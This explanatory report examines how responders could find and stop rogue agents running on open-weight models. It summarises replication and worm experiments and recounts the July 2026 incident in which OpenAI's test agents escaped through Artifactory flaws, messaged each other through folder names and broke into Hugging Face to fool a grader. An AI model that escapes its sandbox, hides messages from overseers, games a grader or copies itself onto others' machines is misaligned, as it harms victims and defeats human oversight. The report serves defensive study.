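# Responding to rogue AI agents built on open-weight models when no developer can shut them down

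## What is a rogue agent with no controlling developer?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands or using accounts. A rogue agent is one that nobody controls, including whoever started it. If the company that made the agent's model runs it on its own servers, the company can stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model, and can read the logs afterwards to find out what happened. Such a company is the agent's controlling developer.

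Some agents have no controlling developer. They are built on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The publisher, the organisation that released the weights, usually cannot control the copies. If an agent built on one of those copies went rogue, US officials would have to find it, understand it and stop it without the publisher's help. How hard this would be depends on what the agent needs to run and who controls each of those things.

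### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The website Advance.hr compares the model to an engine and the agent to the whole car. The rest of the agent can be a fairly short program that sends the model a goal, runs whatever command the model returns, sends back the result, and repeats until something stops it.

So an agent needs weights, the numbers that, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), define how a model behaves. It needs the program around them, and computing power for both. For most tasks it also needs accounts (email, cloud storage, other people's passwords if it has stolen any), and sooner or later it needs money, because servers cost money. Control of these parts shifts once the weights are public:

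| Part | Who controls it when the model is closed | Who controls it when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The controlling developer | Whoever holds a copy |
| Software around the model | Whoever set up the agent | Whoever set up the agent |
| Computing power | The developer for the model; the user or a hosting provider for the software | A hosting provider, or the owner of the machine |
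| Accounts | The developer for access to the model; other companies for the rest | The companies that issued them |
| Money | Banks and payment companies, plus the developer, which can turn a customer away | Banks and payment companies |

With a closed model, the developer appears in four of the five rows and can halt every copy of the agent at once with a single decision. This is called revocation, which means ending an agent's access to its model by closing accounts, cancelling keys or stopping the servers. With public weights, most of the controls still exist, but they belong to companies that have never heard of the agent and that each see a small part of it. Of these companies, the most important are hosting providers, which rent out computing power, storage or model access.

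The table simplifies in one respect. A publisher may also sell access to its open model on its own servers, and an agent that relies on that service does have a controlling developer, even though the weights are public. An agent on a strong open model is also limited in where it can run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a theory of containment on this kind of dependence, in which responders target the infrastructure that an AI system needs to survive. For a system operating worldwide, that means datacentres, networks, power, factories and robots. Datacentres and networks are relevant to today's agents, but factories and robots apply only to a much more advanced system.

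### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are files, so anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that can run without contacting the publisher. If the publisher deletes the originals, newcomers have one fewer place to get the weights, but existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what a developer can do about a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit it, spot anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the model, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model, strip out its safety features, compress it for cheaper machines, build it into an agent and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

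Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights whenever it likes but cannot take them back. Even a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and nobody is there to install it on a rogue agent's servers. A publisher therefore has to use whatever control it has before release. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after that point, the framework recommends shifting to "ecosystem-level responses", which means that others have to deal with the problem.

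### Situations that look alike

In 2026, people used "rogue AI" to mean several different things. One was a closed model escaping a test. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Such an escape is alarming, but a company runs the model and can turn it off.

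If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can't shut down the stolen copy, just as the developer of an open-weight model can't shut down a downloaded one. But theft is a different problem because the closed model's developer still knows the model better than anyone, has test results that nobody else has, and has strong reasons to help.

Criminals also use open models as tools. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. A consultant's blog is thin evidence for an incident of that size. Furze does not count it as rogue AI, which seems right for a criminal's tool. No developer can switch the model off, but a person is giving the orders, and police can look for that person.

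When nobody directs an open-weight agent, responders have no company or culprit to go to. Whoever started it may have lost interest, lost the password, gone to prison, or given it a broad goal without ever meaning to supervise it. A criminal's agent can suddenly become undirected, and the victims' logs might look the same before and after, so responders could work for some time without knowing whether anyone was directing it.

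Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classifies rogue activity by what the AI system does, regardless of who is behind it. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as human hackers and computer worms have done for decades. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the system. Full escape means the system runs where its developer cannot reach it. Writing in October 2026, Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out had already happened. Full escape was still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby", and a fourth type, insider infiltration, was also hypothetical.

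An agent can harm outsiders without breaking out of its test environment. Scientific American reported on tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond what the test allowed. These included contacting real people with malicious files. The agents had not broken out, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

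Sourbut's scheme needs an adjustment for open weights. Breaking out and full escape both assume that the agent starts in a container, but a downloaded model may never have been in one. Anyone who rents a server, copies the weights onto it and starts the program has already put the agent where a closed model would arrive only after a full escape. The absence of any full escape so far is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The hard part for an open-weight agent is to keep running. It has to keep paying for machines, and it has to replicate faster than hosting providers shut down its old copies. Replication means setting up a working copy of itself, or of another model that carries on its task, on another machine. Researchers have tried this in experiments.

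### When a rogue agent counts as a loss of control

Officials and researchers usually discuss these dangers as "loss of control". The most widely used definition comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on advisers from more than 30 countries. They define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary has a slightly looser wording, "no clear path to regaining control".

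A rogue agent does not automatically meet that definition. If an undirected agent runs on one rented server, nobody controls what it does, but the hosting provider can stop it by switching off the machine. This is neither costly nor difficult once somebody has noticed the agent and decided to act. If the same agent runs on many servers in several countries, with new copies starting as old ones stop, shutting it down becomes more costly until the definition begins to fit. Nobody has settled at what point it does. Gruetzemacher adopts the strict wording because it limits the subject to catastrophes.

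Others grade loss of control on a scale. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, describes a scale by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviation" covers harm short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. An open-weight agent spreading over rented servers would probably start as a deviation and could become a bounded loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, uses levels from 0 to 5, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. On a graded scale like this, an event can count as some degree of loss of control even though a company can still shut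 the system down.

Several definitions of loss of control work badly when there is no controlling developer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that definition, a publisher loses control of its model at the first download, and every harmless chatbot running on a copy counts as a loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", but people can only shut down particular copies of a published model. Bengio and colleagues' phrase "anyone's control" avoids both problems because it covers hosting providers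 and police as well as developers.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely. Z.AI has a stake in that judgement because it publishes open weights, but the judgement may well be correct. It concerns how often things go wrong, not what can be done afterwards. According to the same framework, once the weights are out, the publisher cannot monitor deployments, trace misuse to its source or retract the model.

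### Ways for a developer to be missing

"Ask the developer" is ambiguous advice when a model's weights are public. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines an AI developer as any organisation that "designs, builds, or adapts" AI models or systems. An agent built on an open-weight model can have several such developers, each unavailable for a different reason.

The model's publisher may be well known and still have no control over the agent. It can help officials by telling them how it trained the model and how the model did in tests, but it can't tell them where the copies are. The publisher may also be abroad. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China has embraced open-weight models, so American officials might well be questioning a Chinese company.

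In other cases the agent runs on a derivative, a model that an unknown person made by modifying published weights. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted numerous open-weight models that people had retrained to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for ordinary users who could never have done the work themselves. The original publisher's knowledge then becomes unreliable, because it tested a different model. Even well-meant retraining on harmless data can weaken safeguards. Publishers can embed a fingerprint in the weights to help trace derivatives back to their origin, but fingerprints are harder to sustain in an open model than in one that stays on its developer's servers. A fingerprint that did survive would identify the original model but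 not the person who modified it.

It may also be impossible to find the person who started the agent. Then even a publisher that answers every question about an unmodified model cannot say what goal the agent received, which software surrounds the model, or which passwords the agent began with, because only the person who set it up knew. All of these gaps can occur together, as they do in the following case.

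### The invented case

In this invented case, a Chinese company publishes the weights of a capable model. Somebody using a pseudonym retrains the model to remove its safeguards and posts this derivative online. An unknown person downloads it, connects it to agent software, starts the agent on a server rented under a false name from a US hosting provider, and then stops giving it instructions. The agent breaks into businesses and uses the accounts and money it finds there to rent more servers from the same provider, a second US provider and a provider abroad. It also hijacks home devices such as routers and cameras. Most of these are too weak to run the model, so the agent uses them to relay its traffic and to store the passwords and scripts it would need to restart elsewhere. Security staff at one of the businesses are the first to notice anything. The Chinese company cannot see or stop any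 of this, and nobody knows who made the derivative or can find the person who started the agent.

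## Can such an agent spread and keep running today?

In 2026, three research groups had AI agents install working models on one machine after another without human help. All three made this easy by telling the agents to spread and giving them poorly protected targets. An agent like the one in the invented case could therefore probably spread today if it found enough poorly protected machines, or enough money to rent machines. It is much harder to say how long it would last once people started shutting it down, because nobody tried to remove the copies in any of the three experiments.

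### Earlier work

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, and in March 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could do so. Those agents already had access to the machines they copied themselves to, so they didn't have to break in. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split the problem into parts with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can get resources, copy weights out of a developer's systems, install them elsewhere and stay there. The five models they tested posed no credible threat but managed many of the parts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven models and found them good at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, but poor at installing copies and keeping access.

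In November 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the wider danger, which it called "rogue replication". In METR's account, the danger requires an agent to be misaligned (pursuing aims its developer never intended), get away from the developer, find resources and evade shutdown. The account's authors disagreed about how large a population of such agents could become. In August 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way.

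Open weights make that list much less reassuring. Anyone can retrain a model to be misaligned, or just tell it to spread, and a downloaded copy has no developer to escape from. The agent would still need to get resources and avoid being shut down, and the 2026 experiments are mostly about getting resources.

### Copies in four countries

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a machine and set up a working model there in a single run. Each target machine ran a website with one weakness that the researchers had built in, and the site also held login details for the whole machine. The researchers named the target and instructed the agent to break in and install a complete model and the software that drives it. A run succeeded if the new model answered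 requests.

The number in a Qwen model's name below is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
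| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Several models often refused the task, and the headline rates exclude those runs. This considerably overstates how well an ordinary copy of Qwen3.5-122B would do. For a derivative like the one in the invented case, the headline rate is probably the fairer figure, because removing a model's safeguards also removes most of its refusals. The samples are also small. With 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%, so its tie with GPT-5.4 may be due to chance.

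Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but the share of runs that produced a working copy had risen from 6% to 81%. Almost all of that increase came from installing the model properly after breaking in.

The agents running on closed models reached them over the internet and had no access to their weights, so they copied the open weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had stored on the first machine. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, though nobody had suggested it. If an agent running on Claude went rogue and did this, Anthropic could revoke its access, but the copies would keep running on an open-weight model that no developer could shut down.

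Such copies would be weaker than the agent that made them. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of its first-round runs. When the researchers started new runs against new targets from machines an agent had set up, the rate fell to 9% in the second round and 6% in the third.

For their best-known result, Air and colleagues used four servers from three hosting providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server with one instruction, then left it alone. It broke into the American server, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next copy reached the server in India. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

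The researchers had also prepared the route, so that every copy found its next target under the same name and none had to search the internet for a victim. One completed chain is weak evidence of how often chains complete. If each step had the same one-in-three odds as the model's first-round runs, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade simulator in which one agent becomes about 13,000 in 12 hours. That is an upper limit, because the number of agents would have to double nearly fourteen times, once every 53 minutes, with every copy succeeding every time and never running short of targets.

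### A worm that runs on its victims' machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks rely on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that works out a new attack for each machine it targets. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models).

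They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had security software.

The worm identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts, took full control in about 53% of those cases, and then installed a working copy 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 38%. Most failures to take full control came from badly written attack code. The model had usually chosen a sensible approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, and newer models tend to get better at this.

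Failed attacks did little to hold the worm back, however, because different copies kept retrying the same machines. By the end of the week, the worm was running on an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. Its spread was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. Growth never approached the simulator's rate of doubling every 53 minutes, though a network of 33 machines leaves little room for that.

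Guan and colleagues also added three machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given the published information about these flaws, the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching still helps against a worm like this, but defenders have to do it faster, and fixing one flaw blocks only one way in.

The worm runs on its victims' computers. Infected machines with a suitable GPU run the model, and weaker machines send their queries to them, much as the hijacked home devices in the invented case depend on rented servers. If one GPU machine drops out, the others take over its work. The worm has no account with an AI company and doesn't pay for servers, so the companies that control accounts and money lose most of their ability to stop it. But every machine it uses has an owner who would want control of it back, which isn't true of a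 server that the agent rents for itself.

In the main runs, all the copies shared a central pool of GPUs because the researchers had only 30, so those runs did not fully test this arrangement. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that it can spread widely therefore comes from a different experiment than the evidence that it can support itself.

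The worm's makers also put a lot of expert work into software that compensates for the model's weaknesses, including ready-made tools for installing a copy. The 88% figure depends on those tools. Palisade used general-purpose agent software and got lower rates from its open models. Somebody who starts an agent and forgets about it probably hasn't done months of engineering first, though a criminal group might have.

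The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding and never told it to cover its tracks. It still rewrote its own code several times to get around failures and local security controls, so responders could not assume that every copy was the same.

### A model on fifteen television boxes

Both experiments needed targets with powerful GPUs, which few machines on the open internet have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published on 12 October, examines whether cheap household devices would be enough. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI models could do if misused.

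*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers began by splitting a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word, so 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of writing, would take about 43 minutes. An agent can easily use many times that number of tokens on one task. The researchers did the splitting themselves, so this part of the work showed only that the hardware could hold such a model.

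Researchers next tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters), could set up devices it had never seen. It got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It succeeded in about 45% of its early attempts and in up to 84% once it could read notes from previous attempts. Using these notes requires no retraining, and they can travel with the agent, so a population of agents could get better at this as it spreads. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), giving Qwen the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser made no measurable difference.

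The spreading test used eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, reached all eight in four of five runs. It is far too big for a TV box, and it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the devices.

GLM-5.2 spread small models to the devices but never copied itself to them. If a hosting provider had switched off GLM-5.2's server, the small models would have stayed on the devices but probably could not have spread further. When Zhou and Freeman tested smaller models in GLM-5.2's role, those models could do single steps but failed to carry them out in sequence.

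Anyone could also get into the devices, because the debugging ports that manufacturers use for testing and repair required no password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers call their results an upper bound for this reason, and quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

They forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. Extending the trend by a few months is reasonable enough, but the forecast is for a score on a test with unprotected devices. A small model could match GLM-5.2 by then and still fail to spread to devices with passwords.

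Such an agent would also spread slowly. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, the agent would spread from one device to 2 million in about nine weeks (21 doublings), provided that it never ran out of open devices and nobody cleaned the infected ones.

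### What 2 million devices would add up to

The figure of 2 million comes from Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of machines hijacked without their owners' knowledge) that infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports an estimate of what an AI worm could do with that many. Each group of 15 devices could run one copy of the model, for a total of about 133,000 copies at once. The article puts their combined speed at 80,000 tokens a second, roughly the output of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

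The number of copies is right, since 2,000,000 divided by 15 is about 133,000. But the figure of 80,000 tokens a second doesn't follow from the experiment. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second, 133,000 copies produce about 52,000 tokens a second, which is the output of 26 chips by the article's conversion. To reach 80,000, each group would have to run at 0.6 tokens a second, about 50% faster than the boxes in the test, and the article does not explain the difference.

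Even 52,000 is a generous estimate, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared one local network, whereas hijacked boxes are mostly in different homes and would have to pass work to each other over the internet. Many devices in such a botnet are routers, which usually have less memory than a TV box.

Either total is tiny for 2 million machines, and the agent couldn't combine them to run one fast copy of the model, so it would have a very large number of extremely slow copies. These might suit jobs that split into small independent pieces, such as trying stolen passwords, although ordinary botnets already do those without AI. For an agent with access to proper servers, hijacked home devices are more useful as relays and hiding places, which is how the agent in the invented case uses them.

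### The argument over realism

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the Anthropic work. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the targets required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not achieve what its headline claimed.

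The complaint about orders applies to all three experiments, which measured whether agents can spread, not whether they would try it unprompted. Air and colleagues acknowledge this and report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the success rate it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under pressure once they had access to a system that made it possible. These findings matter a great deal for closed models but less for open-weight models, which anyone can order to spread.

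Kurtzer's criticism of the targets is stronger. Air and colleagues concede that real websites rarely leave login details where theirs did, and that real companies have firewalls and software that watches for intruders. Guan and colleagues concede that a real network would have a few weak machines among many well-protected ones. They defend the individual flaws as realistic, since they took some of them from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That answers the charge that the flaws were artificial, but it doesn't show that an agent could find such flaws across the internet. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test it.

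With household devices the objection is weaker. Kimwolf's operators found 2 million of them.

Another objection is that an agent copying itself would be conspicuous. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 gigabytes, and a TV box would look odd if it suddenly sent or received several gigabytes of them. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move files like these all the time and that their agents varied their methods from run to run. They add that a new copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 10 days cover many intruders who worked hard to stay hidden, and a worm spreading noisily through an office would probably be noticed sooner. Still, the Toronto worm needed only seven days to take over most of its network.

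Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of Anthropic's TV boxes, and gave it control of three household devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one person's evening project with a very small model, but it gives some idea of what a single cheap device can run on its own.

An agent with money can avoid bad hardware by renting. Air and colleagues estimate that a GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a server costs at most $50 a day. AISI found that models are good at dealing with the companies that rent out such machines. The 2026 experiments all had agents break into their targets, which is harder than renting a computer. The agent in the invented case pays for most of its servers with stolen accounts, which is probably the most realistic detail in the case.

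Experts outside the research groups have mostly reacted calmly. One expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered self-replication less urgent for now than ordinary threats such as ransomware and stolen passwords, but saw it as a warning about where those threats are heading. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a much stronger claim from Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, that the world was fast approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". The experiments do not support that claim, because nobody in them was trying to shut anything down.

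### Copying against removal

Epidemiologists measure how many people each infected person infects, and the same measure applies to agents. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it, and dies out if each makes fewer than one. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's researchers propose that defenders aim to bring this number below one.

The experiments give a rough estimate of how quickly defenders would have to remove copies. Suppose a copy on a GPU server tries to copy itself every 50 minutes, about the pace of Palisade's chain, and succeeds one time in three. It would then produce a new copy every two and a half hours on average, and the population would shrink only if defenders removed the average copy within that time. For TV boxes that double in number every three days, defenders would have three or four days.

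Both estimates assume an endless supply of weak targets, so real defenders should have more time. But they would also have to clean up thoroughly. Guan and colleagues point out that copies of their worm that responders miss can retake cleaned machines from anywhere on the network.

### Outside the laboratory

No public report up to early December 2026 describes an AI agent copying itself from machine to machine outside an experiment. In reported real-world cases, agents have carried out only some of the steps involved. Anthropic has disclosed an espionage campaign in which hackers had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of the work, including breaking into systems and stealing passwords. Live Science mentions an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency.

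The lack of cases is good evidence that no such agent has spread widely, because victims would have noticed millions of infected devices or a wave of break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that there aren't a few agents running unnoticed. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the hackers were using Anthropic's service. If an agent were running a downloaded model on a few rented servers, no AI company would have a record of it, and the hosting provider might not be able to distinguish it from any other paying customer.

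## What do responders lose when there is no developer?

The best available comparison is an incident that did have a developer. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. For a week after Hugging Face shut them out, neither company knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face began its response with no developer to ask and finished it with OpenAI's help, so comparing the two stages gives a fair idea of what a developer adds.

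### The July 2026 incident

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws, and switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from outside. They exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used its folder names to post messages, so that agents with separate tasks could communicate.

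They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own software, to run commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of its clusters (groups of linked servers). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Some 44% of them took place on 11 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026).

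The main dates, from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), are:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory, and takes it offline |
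| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to start stopping the tests |
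| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and trace the attack to OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when the language-model system it uses to sort security alerts flagged it. Detection was slower than it could have been because, as noze recounts, nobody connected the alerts from several tools in time.

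Having a developer does not guarantee early detection. OpenAI made the connection eleven days after the agents' first recorded action and a week after the attack ended. It had missed signs in May and June, and started looking in July only because the agents had also attacked its own systems. Even then it found the answer by accident, when its staff came across Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored in somebody else's hosting account. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

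Once OpenAI knew, it could act quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the research models involved, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main one and its derivatives. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it also put a two-week pause on some training of models meant for release.

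Hugging Face had already ended the attack alone a week earlier by cutting off the agents, closing the flaws, rebuilding its servers and replacing the stolen login details. A victim can take all of these steps without a developer, but they protect only that victim, while OpenAI's shutdown protected everyone the agents might have attacked next.

Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI to learn exactly how the agents had escaped. Its investigators could tell that the agents had used some kind of package service, but not which one. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July. OpenAI had also reported the flaws to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, so that JFrog could fix them for other customers.

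OpenAI decided how much to share and when. By 24 July, AI executives were calling for more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The full report came out a month later and still did not include the exact prompt the agents had received (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

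OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate on its premises for six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

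From these they worked out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had seen a swarm of short-lived machines issuing commands, but could not tell how many agents were behind them or how they divided the work.

The records also changed the explanation for the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) said the same when it accepted responsibility in July. But the transcripts showed that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They believed that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool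 the grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the grader did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This matters to responders because they have to guess what an agent will do next. The agents kept going after they had the answers, when anyone who believed the first explanation would have expected them to stop.

Dependence on OpenAI limited the investigation. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

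### What could replace a developer

Judging from the incident, a controlling developer can supply seven things. The table lists a possible substitute for each when an agent runs on public weights. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has tested most of these substitutes on a real rogue agent.

| What a developer supplies | Substitute when the weights are public | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
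| Attribution: whose agent it is | Rental and payment records, and traces on servers that responders seize | Poorly if the person used false names and stolen accounts |
| Revocation | Separate action by each hosting provider and device owner | Well for each machine, slowly for the whole population |
| Logs and reasoning records | Victims' logs, and files on seized servers | Fairly well with a server, poorly without one |
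| The task the agent received | Instructions saved on a seized server, or guesses from its behaviour | Well if responders find the instructions |
| Knowledge of the model's weaknesses | Tests on a downloaded copy | Well for an unmodified model |
| A count of running copies | Reports from hosting providers, and internet scans | Poorly, because it gives only a minimum |
| Confirmation that it has stopped | A long period in which nobody sees it | Poorly, because a copy may be dormant |

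In its announcement on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack was attributed later that month because OpenAI went through its own files and called Hugging Face. If the attacker had been using an open-weight model, there would have been no developer to check its files and tell Hugging Face.

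The agents also left few of the usual leads. They never set up their own command server. According to noze, they passed instructions through public websites, including more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service for testing web requests. Tracing those addresses would have led an investigator to an ordinary company that knew nothing about the attack.

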